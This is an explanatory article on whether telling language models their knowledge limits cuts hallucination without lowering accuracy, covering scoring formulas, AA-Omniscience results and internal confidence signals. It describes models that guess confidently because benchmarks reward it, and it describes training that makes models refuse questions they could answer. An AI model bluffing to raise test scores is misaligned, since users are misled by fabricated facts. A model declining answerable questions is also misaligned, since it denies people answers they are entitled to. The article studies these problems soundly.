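# Whether telling language models their knowledge limits reduces hallucination without costing accuracy

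## What hallucination and knowledge limits are, and why models guess

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent and assured tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai, the paper's first author, has his birthday in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

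All three dates are wrong, and the researchers had asked for a date only if the model knew it. Here, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A story that the user asked for doesn't count, and neither does a wrong date offered openly as a guess. Some researchers instead count any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Kalai's prompt invited the model to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from what it learned in training and those it cannot. Kalai's birthday lies outside DeepSeek-V3's boundary, since a model with the date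 firmly stored would hardly have produced three different ones.

### How a model holds facts

A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers (about 600 billion of them in DeepSeek-V3) that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust the parameters at each step to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After thousands of sentences about the capital of France, the model gives "Paris" nearly all the probability when the next word should name that capital. Unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no entry, the model has no separate record for each fact. If it has never seen Adam Kalai's birthday, it still assigns a probability to every date, and text of that form usually continues with a date.

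Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Prompting, by contrast, doesn't change the parameters. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, and a system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

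Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model's answers can be out of date even for the period before its cutoff. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work on Meta's LLaMA 2, whose training data ran to about 2022 but whose answers tended to reflect the state of things around 2019.

### Having a fact and being able to produce it

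The knowledge boundary is also blurry because a model may store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original article up to the point where the fact appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as known only if the model could answer four questions without that passage, two in each direction (from the band to the club, say, and from the club to the band), getting each right in more than half of the gradable attempts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them unless they first wrote out intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could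 not recall directly. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in pretraining, so the share of stored facts is surely lower for matters such as the birthday of a computer scientist.

Researchers often sort what a model has and lacks into a grid of four cases. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) and *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) both applied this grid to language models. Einstein's birthday is a known known, because models have the date and produce it reliably. An unknown known is a fact that the model has but cannot retrieve. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can say Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there. For a known unknown, OpenAI imagines a small model with no Māori, which can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language.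 Kalai's birthday was an unknown unknown for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the date but gave one anyway.

In this literature, "unknown" can describe a question that nobody can answer or one that a particular model can't answer. Yin and colleagues tested models on 1,032 questions of the first kind, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. A model can learn to recognise such questions from their wording. But the wording of a question about Kalai's birthday, which plenty of people know, doesn't reveal whether the model's training data included the date. A model may therefore be good at spotting unanswerable questions but poor at spotting gaps in its own knowledge, which is the harder task and the one that matters for most hallucinations.

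The unknown knowns cause a different problem. If researchers label facts "unknown" after the model gets a single phrasing of each question wrong, some of those facts will be ones the model could recall when asked another way. A model that learns to decline those questions gives up answers it could have got right.

### Guessing as a product of next-word prediction

Training data contain errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April, that a pretrained model would hallucinate even if every sentence in its training data were true. The proof starts from the principle that generating a valid statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model can be used as a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability and rejecting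 the others. Its error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging them. Spelling is easy to judge because it has patterns a model can learn, but birthdays have no pattern, so a model can judge a birthday no better than chance if the date wasn't in its training data.

From this they derive a figure. Let *s* be the fraction of training facts of some kind that appear exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

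share of false responses ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is, of which more shortly. With a billion examples the two middle terms take off about one percentage point between them. So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should hallucinate on about 20% of birthdays or more. (With only a million examples the same terms take off 12 points, and the guarantee becomes weak.)

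The share of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how often a model will later meet facts it never saw. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 20%, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Training cannot depend on a date that was not in the data, so the proof treats that date as if it were drawn at random after training, and no model can predict such a draw better than chance. The supplement also constructs a learner that comes very close to the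 bound. It memorises every fact it meets, including those it meets once, and all its errors fall on facts it never met.

One of the theorem's main assumptions is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each answer is random and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Birthdays fit this well. Country capitals appear so often that *s* is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit less well. They tend to appear many times, yet models have been notorious for inventing them, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that models represent such facts poorly. The theorem sets a minimum for only one kind of error, and models can make other kinds too.

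The other assumption is that the model is calibrated. In general, calibration means that confidence matches the frequency of being right, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak version, in which the responses that the model gives more than a certain probability appear about as often in its output as in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards this because whenever the two frequencies differ, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. But it also leads the model to guess. People who write about birthdays mostly state them, so a model that matches their text will state dates about as often, whether or not it has the right one. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors but would be badly calibrated in this sense.

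For that reason, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and reject the common claim that it is inevitable in general. A system that answers from a lookup table and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to every other question, never hallucinates. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can also move a model away from the frequencies of its training text. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

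Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem experimentally. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. Hallucination rose more slowly than the share because the models also became worse calibrated. The researchers then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and hallucination fell by up to 40% while accuracy held steady. In experiments that included fine-tuned language models, repetition significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight configurations. The models are far smaller than those in commercial use, and the paper was reviewed by Kalai and Vempala, who had proved the original version of the theorem. Still, the result bears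 directly on the trade-off between errors and accuracy, although the researchers changed the training data and told the models nothing about their limits.

### Guessing as a way to pass tests

Although later training can undo the habit of guessing, it survives in finished products. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess can never lower the score, which is also why students bluff in written exams. A model with no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it names a date and no chance if it abstains. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains whenever it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher even though it is the one that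 hallucinates.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks to see how common this is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors.

The mathematics here is simple and beyond dispute. The claim that the scores shape the models is about how companies behave, and the evidence for it is more circumstantial. Developers publish these scores and consider them when choosing data, methods and finished models. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but accuracy scores can still favor a model that makes more errors. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini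 but made about three times as many errors, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini.

### What it would mean to fix this

There are broadly three ways to make a model act on its limits. The easiest is to tell it in the prompt, with a line such as "answer only if you are sure". A line like this failed in Kalai's birthday question, but one question is little evidence of how often such instructions fail.

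Developers can also train the model to decline. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a typical method, in which researchers asked a model trivia questions and then trained it to give a fixed refusal ("This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge...") to the ones it didn't know. The training data depends heavily on which questions count as known. In the paper's default setting, a question counts as known only if the model gets it right on every try, so the model is trained to refuse even a question it gets right nine times out of ten.

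Finally, developers can train the model to express doubt when it answers, by adding "I'm not certain" or a confidence percentage. The user still gets the answer, with a warning that it may be wrong.

Any of these methods can reduce hallucination uselessly, by making a model decline questions regardless of whether it would answer them correctly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, and after some intervention declines 30 of them. If it picks those 30 blindly, it will on average lose 18 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones, and it will be no more reliable on the questions it still answers. If it can perfectly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it will decline only questions it would have got wrong, keeping all 60 right answers and leaving only 10 wrong ones. Both versions abstain equally often and hallucinate less than the original. Each method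 therefore has to be tested for whether telling a model its limits reduces its errors and whether it also reduces its correct answers.

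## How errors, refusals and accuracy are scored, and where current models stand

Any method of making a model aware of its limits is judged by how many questions the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer. Almost every published measure is a ratio of these counts, and which of two models scores better often depends on the ratio used.

### Five measures on the same hundred questions

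Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and declines the remaining 40.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstentions count the same as errors, so A scores higher, 50% to 45%. Attempted accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer, which is 50% for A and 75% for B (45 out of 60). Attempted accuracy is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

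The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. A missed 50 questions and answered all 50 wrongly, so its rate is 100%. B missed 55 and answered 15 of them wrongly, so its rate is 27%. The rate is easily mistaken for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 15% for B, or the share of given answers that are wrong, which is 25% for B.

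SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, comes with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. (A harmonic mean is an average that sits closer to the lower of the two numbers.) If a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, the formula simplifies to

*F* = 2*c* / (*n* + *a*)

which gives 50% for A and 56% for B. The F-score is fairly kind to guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability *p*, adds 2 to the numerator, so on average it pays to attempt any question where *p* is above *F*/2. For model B that means guessing whenever it has a better than 28% chance.

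The last measure adds one point for each right answer, subtracts *L* points for each wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. With *L* = 1, A scores 0 because its 50 errors cancel its 50 right answers, while B scores 30.

So A is more accurate, and B does better on every other measure. A useful comparison is model C, which is the same as A except that it declines 40 questions picked at random. On average, C gives 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

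| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 50 / 50 / 0 | 45 / 15 / 40 | 30 / 30 / 40 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Attempted accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 27% | 43% |
| F-score | 50% | 56% | 38% |
| Score at *L* = 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Score at *L* = 3 | −100 | 0 | −60 |

C's hallucination rate is less than half of A's, although C declined questions without regard to whether it knew the answers. A paper that reports only a lower hallucination rate therefore shows very little. C's attempted accuracy stays at 50%, but a model could score 100% on that measure by answering only the question it is surest of and declining the other 99. Publishing all three counts is safest because readers can calculate the other measures from them.

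### What an error should cost

The penalty *L* also tells a model when to answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

and declining earns zero. Answering is the better bet when *p* > *L*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

This *t* is the confidence threshold. With *L* = 0, the rule on ordinary accuracy benchmarks, the threshold is 0 and a model should always guess. With *L* = 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold rises to 75% with *L* = 3 and 90% with *L* = 9.

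Exam boards have used this arithmetic for decades. Until 2016 the SAT, the American college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That penalty puts the threshold at one fifth, the chance of picking the right option at random, so random guessing did not raise a student's expected score.

By the same formula, a small penalty for wrong answers is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose B is the same as A except that it declines 40 questions, of which A got 5 right and 35 wrong. A's chance of being right on those was 12.5%, so declining them improves the score once the threshold exceeds 12.5%, which corresponds to *L* = 1/7. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer B.

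The right value of *L* depends on what people will do with the answers, so statistics alone can't determine it. A wrong answer in a pub quiz is about as bad as no answer, but a wrong drug dose is far worse than "look it up". At *L* = 9, B scores −90 and would do better to decline every question. That score would be harsh if the test had not stated the penalty for an error, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests with open rubrics, where the questions state how answers are marked. The rule also assumes that a model has a usable estimate of *p*.

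A higher penalised score, like a lower hallucination rate, can come from better judgement or just from answering fewer questions. If a model's attempted accuracy is below the threshold, each answer loses points on average, so the model gains by declining questions at random. At *L* = 3, for example, model C, which declines blindly, beats A by 40 points.

### OpenAI's two small models

These choices make a big difference with real models. Kalai and colleagues compared OpenAI's o4-mini with the reasoning version of the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

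The older model, o4-mini, is two points ahead of GPT-5-mini on accuracy. But its attempted accuracy is 24%, against 46% for GPT-5-mini, and its hallucination rate is 99%, against 33%. Their F-scores are closer, at 24% for o4-mini and 30% for GPT-5-mini. With *L* = 1, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-mini −4, both below the 0 that a model would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Random abstention can't easily explain GPT-5-mini's result. If o4-mini had attempted a random 48% of the questions, it would have answered about 12% of all the questions correctly, while GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly. Either GPT-5-mini tends to abstain more often on questions it would get wrong, or it would answer more questions correctly than o4-mini if both attempted them all, or both. The published counts fit any mixture of the two explanations.

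### AA-Omniscience

The most useful public figures on current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025). The original test had 6,000 questions. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. To make this version, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, fixed ambiguous ones and added new ones. Each model gets one try at each question, without tools such as web search. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then marks every answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

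The hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the definition used above, except that partly right answers count in the denominator but not as hallucinations. They are rare enough to make little difference. The test's main score, now called the net score and formerly the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This means Artificial Analysis sets *L* = 1 and asks models to answer when they are more likely to be right than wrong.

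When the test came out in November 2025, only three frontier models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the leading companies led for different reasons, Anthropic because its models had low hallucination rates and OpenAI and xAI because theirs had higher accuracy. Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both got 39% of questions right, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%.

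### Where current models stand

In the table below, the word in brackets is the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers. The wrong-answer column and the figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the other figures. Scores on v1 and v1.1 are not directly comparable, because v1.1 leaves out v1's easy questions, which lowered most models' net scores.

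| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | v1.1 | at most about 66% | 4% | at most about 4% | at most 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | v1 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
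| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows that a model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 57%, the best of any model at the time, but it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not get right. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined or partially answered about 6. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark*, a blog post from Live in the Future, puts the ratio at 1.51 because it divides the 86% by the 57%, although the two percentages have different denominators. The post correctly notes that AA-Omniscience tests obscure knowledge, and that nobody should expect an 86% rate when GPT-5.5 summarises a document.

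Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads v1.1 on both accuracy (79) and net score (67). The difference between the two scores means that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. It failed to answer 21 of every hundred questions correctly, and 12 wrong answers out of those 21 gives the 57% hallucination rate in the table (rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%). Grok 4's rate a year earlier was only slightly higher, at 64%, but it gave wrong answers to 39% of all questions, so models with similar hallucination rates can give very different numbers of wrong answers.

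Dividing by the missed questions can also lower a model's overall score when it learns more. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of the nine or so questions per hundred that it now declines or half-answers, and nothing else changed, its accuracy would rise to 84%. It would still make 12 errors per hundred questions, but those would be 12 of only 16 missed questions, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%. The company's main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%. The five extra right answers would add half a point to Fable 5.2's index and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.9, for a net loss of about 0.4 points.

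Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, ties with Gemini 4 Argon for the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%. Artificial Analysis lists three settings of Fable 5.2 as the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64. Because it makes so few errors, its accuracy can't be much above 66%. It must therefore decline or only partly answer at least about a third of the questions, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2.

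Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher depends on *L*. With *L* = 1, Fable 5.2 does. With *L* = 3, its score falls to 43, and Gemini would overtake it with an accuracy of only about 49%. With *L* = 9, Fable 5.2 falls to −29, and Gemini would score higher with almost any accuracy. The company's choice of *L* = 1 is reasonable, but it favours a model that attempts nearly every question over one that would suit a hospital better.

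OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy on v1.1 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). On v1, its predecessors had already clearly moved away from GPT-5.5's tendency to answer almost everything. The hallucination rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose 4 points (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). In the cheaper Sol line, the rate fell from 60% to 54% and accuracy rose 8 points (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026).

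Developers' own hallucination figures can differ greatly from these. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later 2%, while the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The denominator explains only part of the gap between 2% and 51%, because GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was at most 65%, which means it answered at least 17% of all questions wrongly. The AA-Omniscience questions must also be much harder than OpenAI's, or its definition of an error stricter. A hallucination rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its question set and formula.

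### Size, reasoning and the willingness to decline

Artificial Analysis (2026) observes a strong positive relationship between parameter count and accuracy on AA-Omniscience among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The company had earlier suggested that size might explain why Grok 4 ranked first in accuracy, since Elon Musk had said the model had 3 trillion parameters.

Hallucination rates don't follow size in the same way. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis showed the lowest rate on v1, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. On v1.1, the tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. As with OpenAI's imagined model that knows no Māori, the low rate is easy to achieve and is of little use to someone with a question about contract law.

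Hallucination rates vary widely among large models. Oliver Shrimpton's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) lists 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. Shrimpton attributes the difference to size, concluding that very large models never learned to admit ignorance. But GLM-5.2 is also very large, and Jackson and colleagues had already placed Llama 3.1 405B, another large model, among those with low hallucination rates and modest knowledge. Comparing two models from different companies can't separate the effect of size from that of training, and differences in training seem the likelier explanation.

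Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested abstention more broadly in *AbstentionBench*, with 20 models and 20 sets of questions. They found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and that training models to reason at length made abstention worse, by 24% on average. Many of their questions were unanswerable because they rested on a false premise, left out necessary information or asked about something still unknown. Their results, like those of Yin and colleagues, therefore apply only partly to factual recall. The models are also well over a year old.

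Newer results are more favorable to reasoning. On v1.1, Fable 5.2 gets 77% right at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67, so its wrong answers stay at 12 or 13 per hundred while its right answers increase. This would be expected if some of the extra reasoning helps the model recall facts it has stored but can't produce directly, as Calderon and colleagues found. More reasoning didn't help GPT-6 Astra on v1, where its net score was 44 at high effort and 43 with more. These comparisons vary only how long a finished model reasons, whereas *AbstentionBench* looked at what reasoning training does to a model, so both findings can be right.

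All these tests use short answers, but in long answers, errors also lead to further errors. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models from three families write long factual answers and checked each claim. On one of the three benchmarks, 63% of claims at the beginning of answers were unsupported for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family (0.6 billion parameters), compared with 11% for the largest (32 billion). By the end of the answers, the unsupported share had grown by 14% in relative terms for the smallest model and by 153% for the largest.

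The paper's title oversells this result. The large model's error rate rises by 153%, from 11% to about 28% by the end of its answer, while the small model's ends at about 72%. The large model is more reliable throughout, although its error rate rises by a larger percentage. The study didn't measure abstention, but its results suggest a problem for models that decline to answer only when they are uncertain. After the first fabricated claim, the model's uncertainty drops back within about one word, even though the claims that follow are more likely to be false. Its uncertainty would therefore give little warning of those later errors.

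### Why rankings of models can't settle the question

GPT-6 Astra hallucinates far less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scores 4 points higher on accuracy. Artificial Analysis remarks that, unlike in some other models, the improvement did not reduce accuracy. That correctly describes the product, but Astra is a different model from Sol and probably knows more, so the comparison doesn't prove that a model can hallucinate far less without losing accuracy. If Astra's extra knowledge raised accuracy by 10 points and its new caution lowered it by 6, the published result would be the same 4-point gain.

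A higher hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model has become less aware of its limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, and The Decoder attributes the rise to its answering more often when uncertain. Yet its net score rose by 7 points. Opus 5 may have learned more of the answers, leaving fewer but harder questions for it to get wrong.

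According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score didn't change. With *L* = 3, it would have fallen by about 3.6 points. The equal rises are what would happen if Fable 5.1 had the same knowledge as Fable 5 and answered a few more questions on which it had an even chance of being right. But nobody can tell from these totals whether that happened, since Fable 5.1 may have learned some facts and become more likely to answer others wrongly. The results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic routes some safety-flagged questions to an older model. For Fable 5, this affected about 8% of the tasks in the company's whole set of tests, mostly scientific ones.

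To isolate the effect of awareness, a researcher has to put the same questions to the same model with and without the warning or training. The researcher also needs to know how the model would have answered the questions it declined, and the unmodified model's answers show this. If model B is model A with a warning in its prompt, the 40 abstentions lost 5 right answers and prevented 35 wrong ones, which most people would accept. But if B is a separate model that would have got 60 questions right had it tried them all, the same published scores mean that its abstentions lost 15 right answers and prevented only 25 wrong ones.

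## What a model can detect about its own ignorance, and what acting on it costs

A model can decline as selectively as model B only if its internal state differs between the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. For each question, the model's computation produces some signal of familiarity or confidence, and the model answers if the signal is above a threshold and declines if it is below. A developer can set the threshold explicitly in a separate program that reads the signal. In an ordinary chatbot, nobody sets the threshold, and it depends on how strongly training and the prompt favor guessing over saying "I don't know".

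A model's signal of its own ignorance may be too weak to separate right answers from wrong ones, or it may be strong but have little influence on what the model writes. The threshold for answering may also be too high or too low for the user. A prompt that only makes a model more cautious moves the threshold without changing the signal.

### Signals of knowing and not knowing

The simplest signal is the probability that the model gives to the first token of its answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). It works less well when an answer has several phrasings, because "14 March" and "March 14" split the probability between them. Researchers can instead put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, one of three measures of certainty used by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts the sampled answers into groups with the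 same meaning and computes

entropy ≈ −(1/*C*) × Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢ)

where *C* is the number of groups and *p*(*c*ᵢ) is the probability of group *i*. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai, treated as equally likely, give log 3, or about 1.1.

Another option is to ask the model about itself. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues explored whether models could learn to predict that they know an answer before proposing one, which they called "I know" prediction. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, get a similar estimate without training. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, allow only "Yes" or "No", and use the probability of "Yes" as the estimate. This takes little compute because the model never has to write an answer. Other researchers train a probe, a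 small classifier that predicts whether the model knows the answer from the model's internal values as it finishes reading the question.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism behind refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers found a circuit (a set of connected internal features) that is on by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature activates and switches the circuit off. The circuit stays on for the unknown name Michael Batkin, and Claude declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

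The same misfire happens naturally when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and the model invents the details. Something like this may have happened with Kalai's birthday, since DeepSeek-V3 was probably trained on some of his papers. A signal that tracks whether a person is familiar to the model is a poor guide to whether the model has a particular fact about them.

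*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the model refuse almost every question, and strengthening the one for known entities could make it hallucinate. So these features influence refusals, although Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

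### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be right on average and still be useless for deciding which questions to decline. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it answers every question if the confidence threshold is below 60% and none if it is above. It lacks discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

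The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 90%, 80% and 50%, and two wrong ones with 60% and 30%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance, because every pair is a tie and ties count as half.

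AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model whose confidence is 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one is badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 98.5% would remove all the wrong answers without removing any right ones. Poor calibration is therefore fairly easy to fix by rescaling the confidences or moving the threshold, but poor discrimination is not easy to fix, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

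Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68–0.72 when writing biographies. These models are old, but the range is a useful reference.

Detection also depends on the signal used. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared signals in five models and found that token probability and semantic uncertainty discriminated better than the models' stated confidence on every dataset. Chen and colleagues' "Yes" probability reached only about 0.65 on trivia questions with a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

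Models also tend to judge whether they are right better after answering than before. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than chance at predicting which mathematics problems it would solve (AUROC 0.50), but it distinguished its correct solutions from its incorrect ones fairly well afterwards (0.79). The gain was modest for factual recall, probably because producing a date gives the model little new information, whereas working through a problem exposes mistakes and dead ends.

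### When the signal doesn't reach the answer

A model can also have a usable signal of its own ignorance without acting on it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began its reply, they compared the scores of its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

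The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's components. Those that promote answering act in the earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier components' combined effect. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself, and declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often. The classifier must therefore have used information that the models contained but failed to use.

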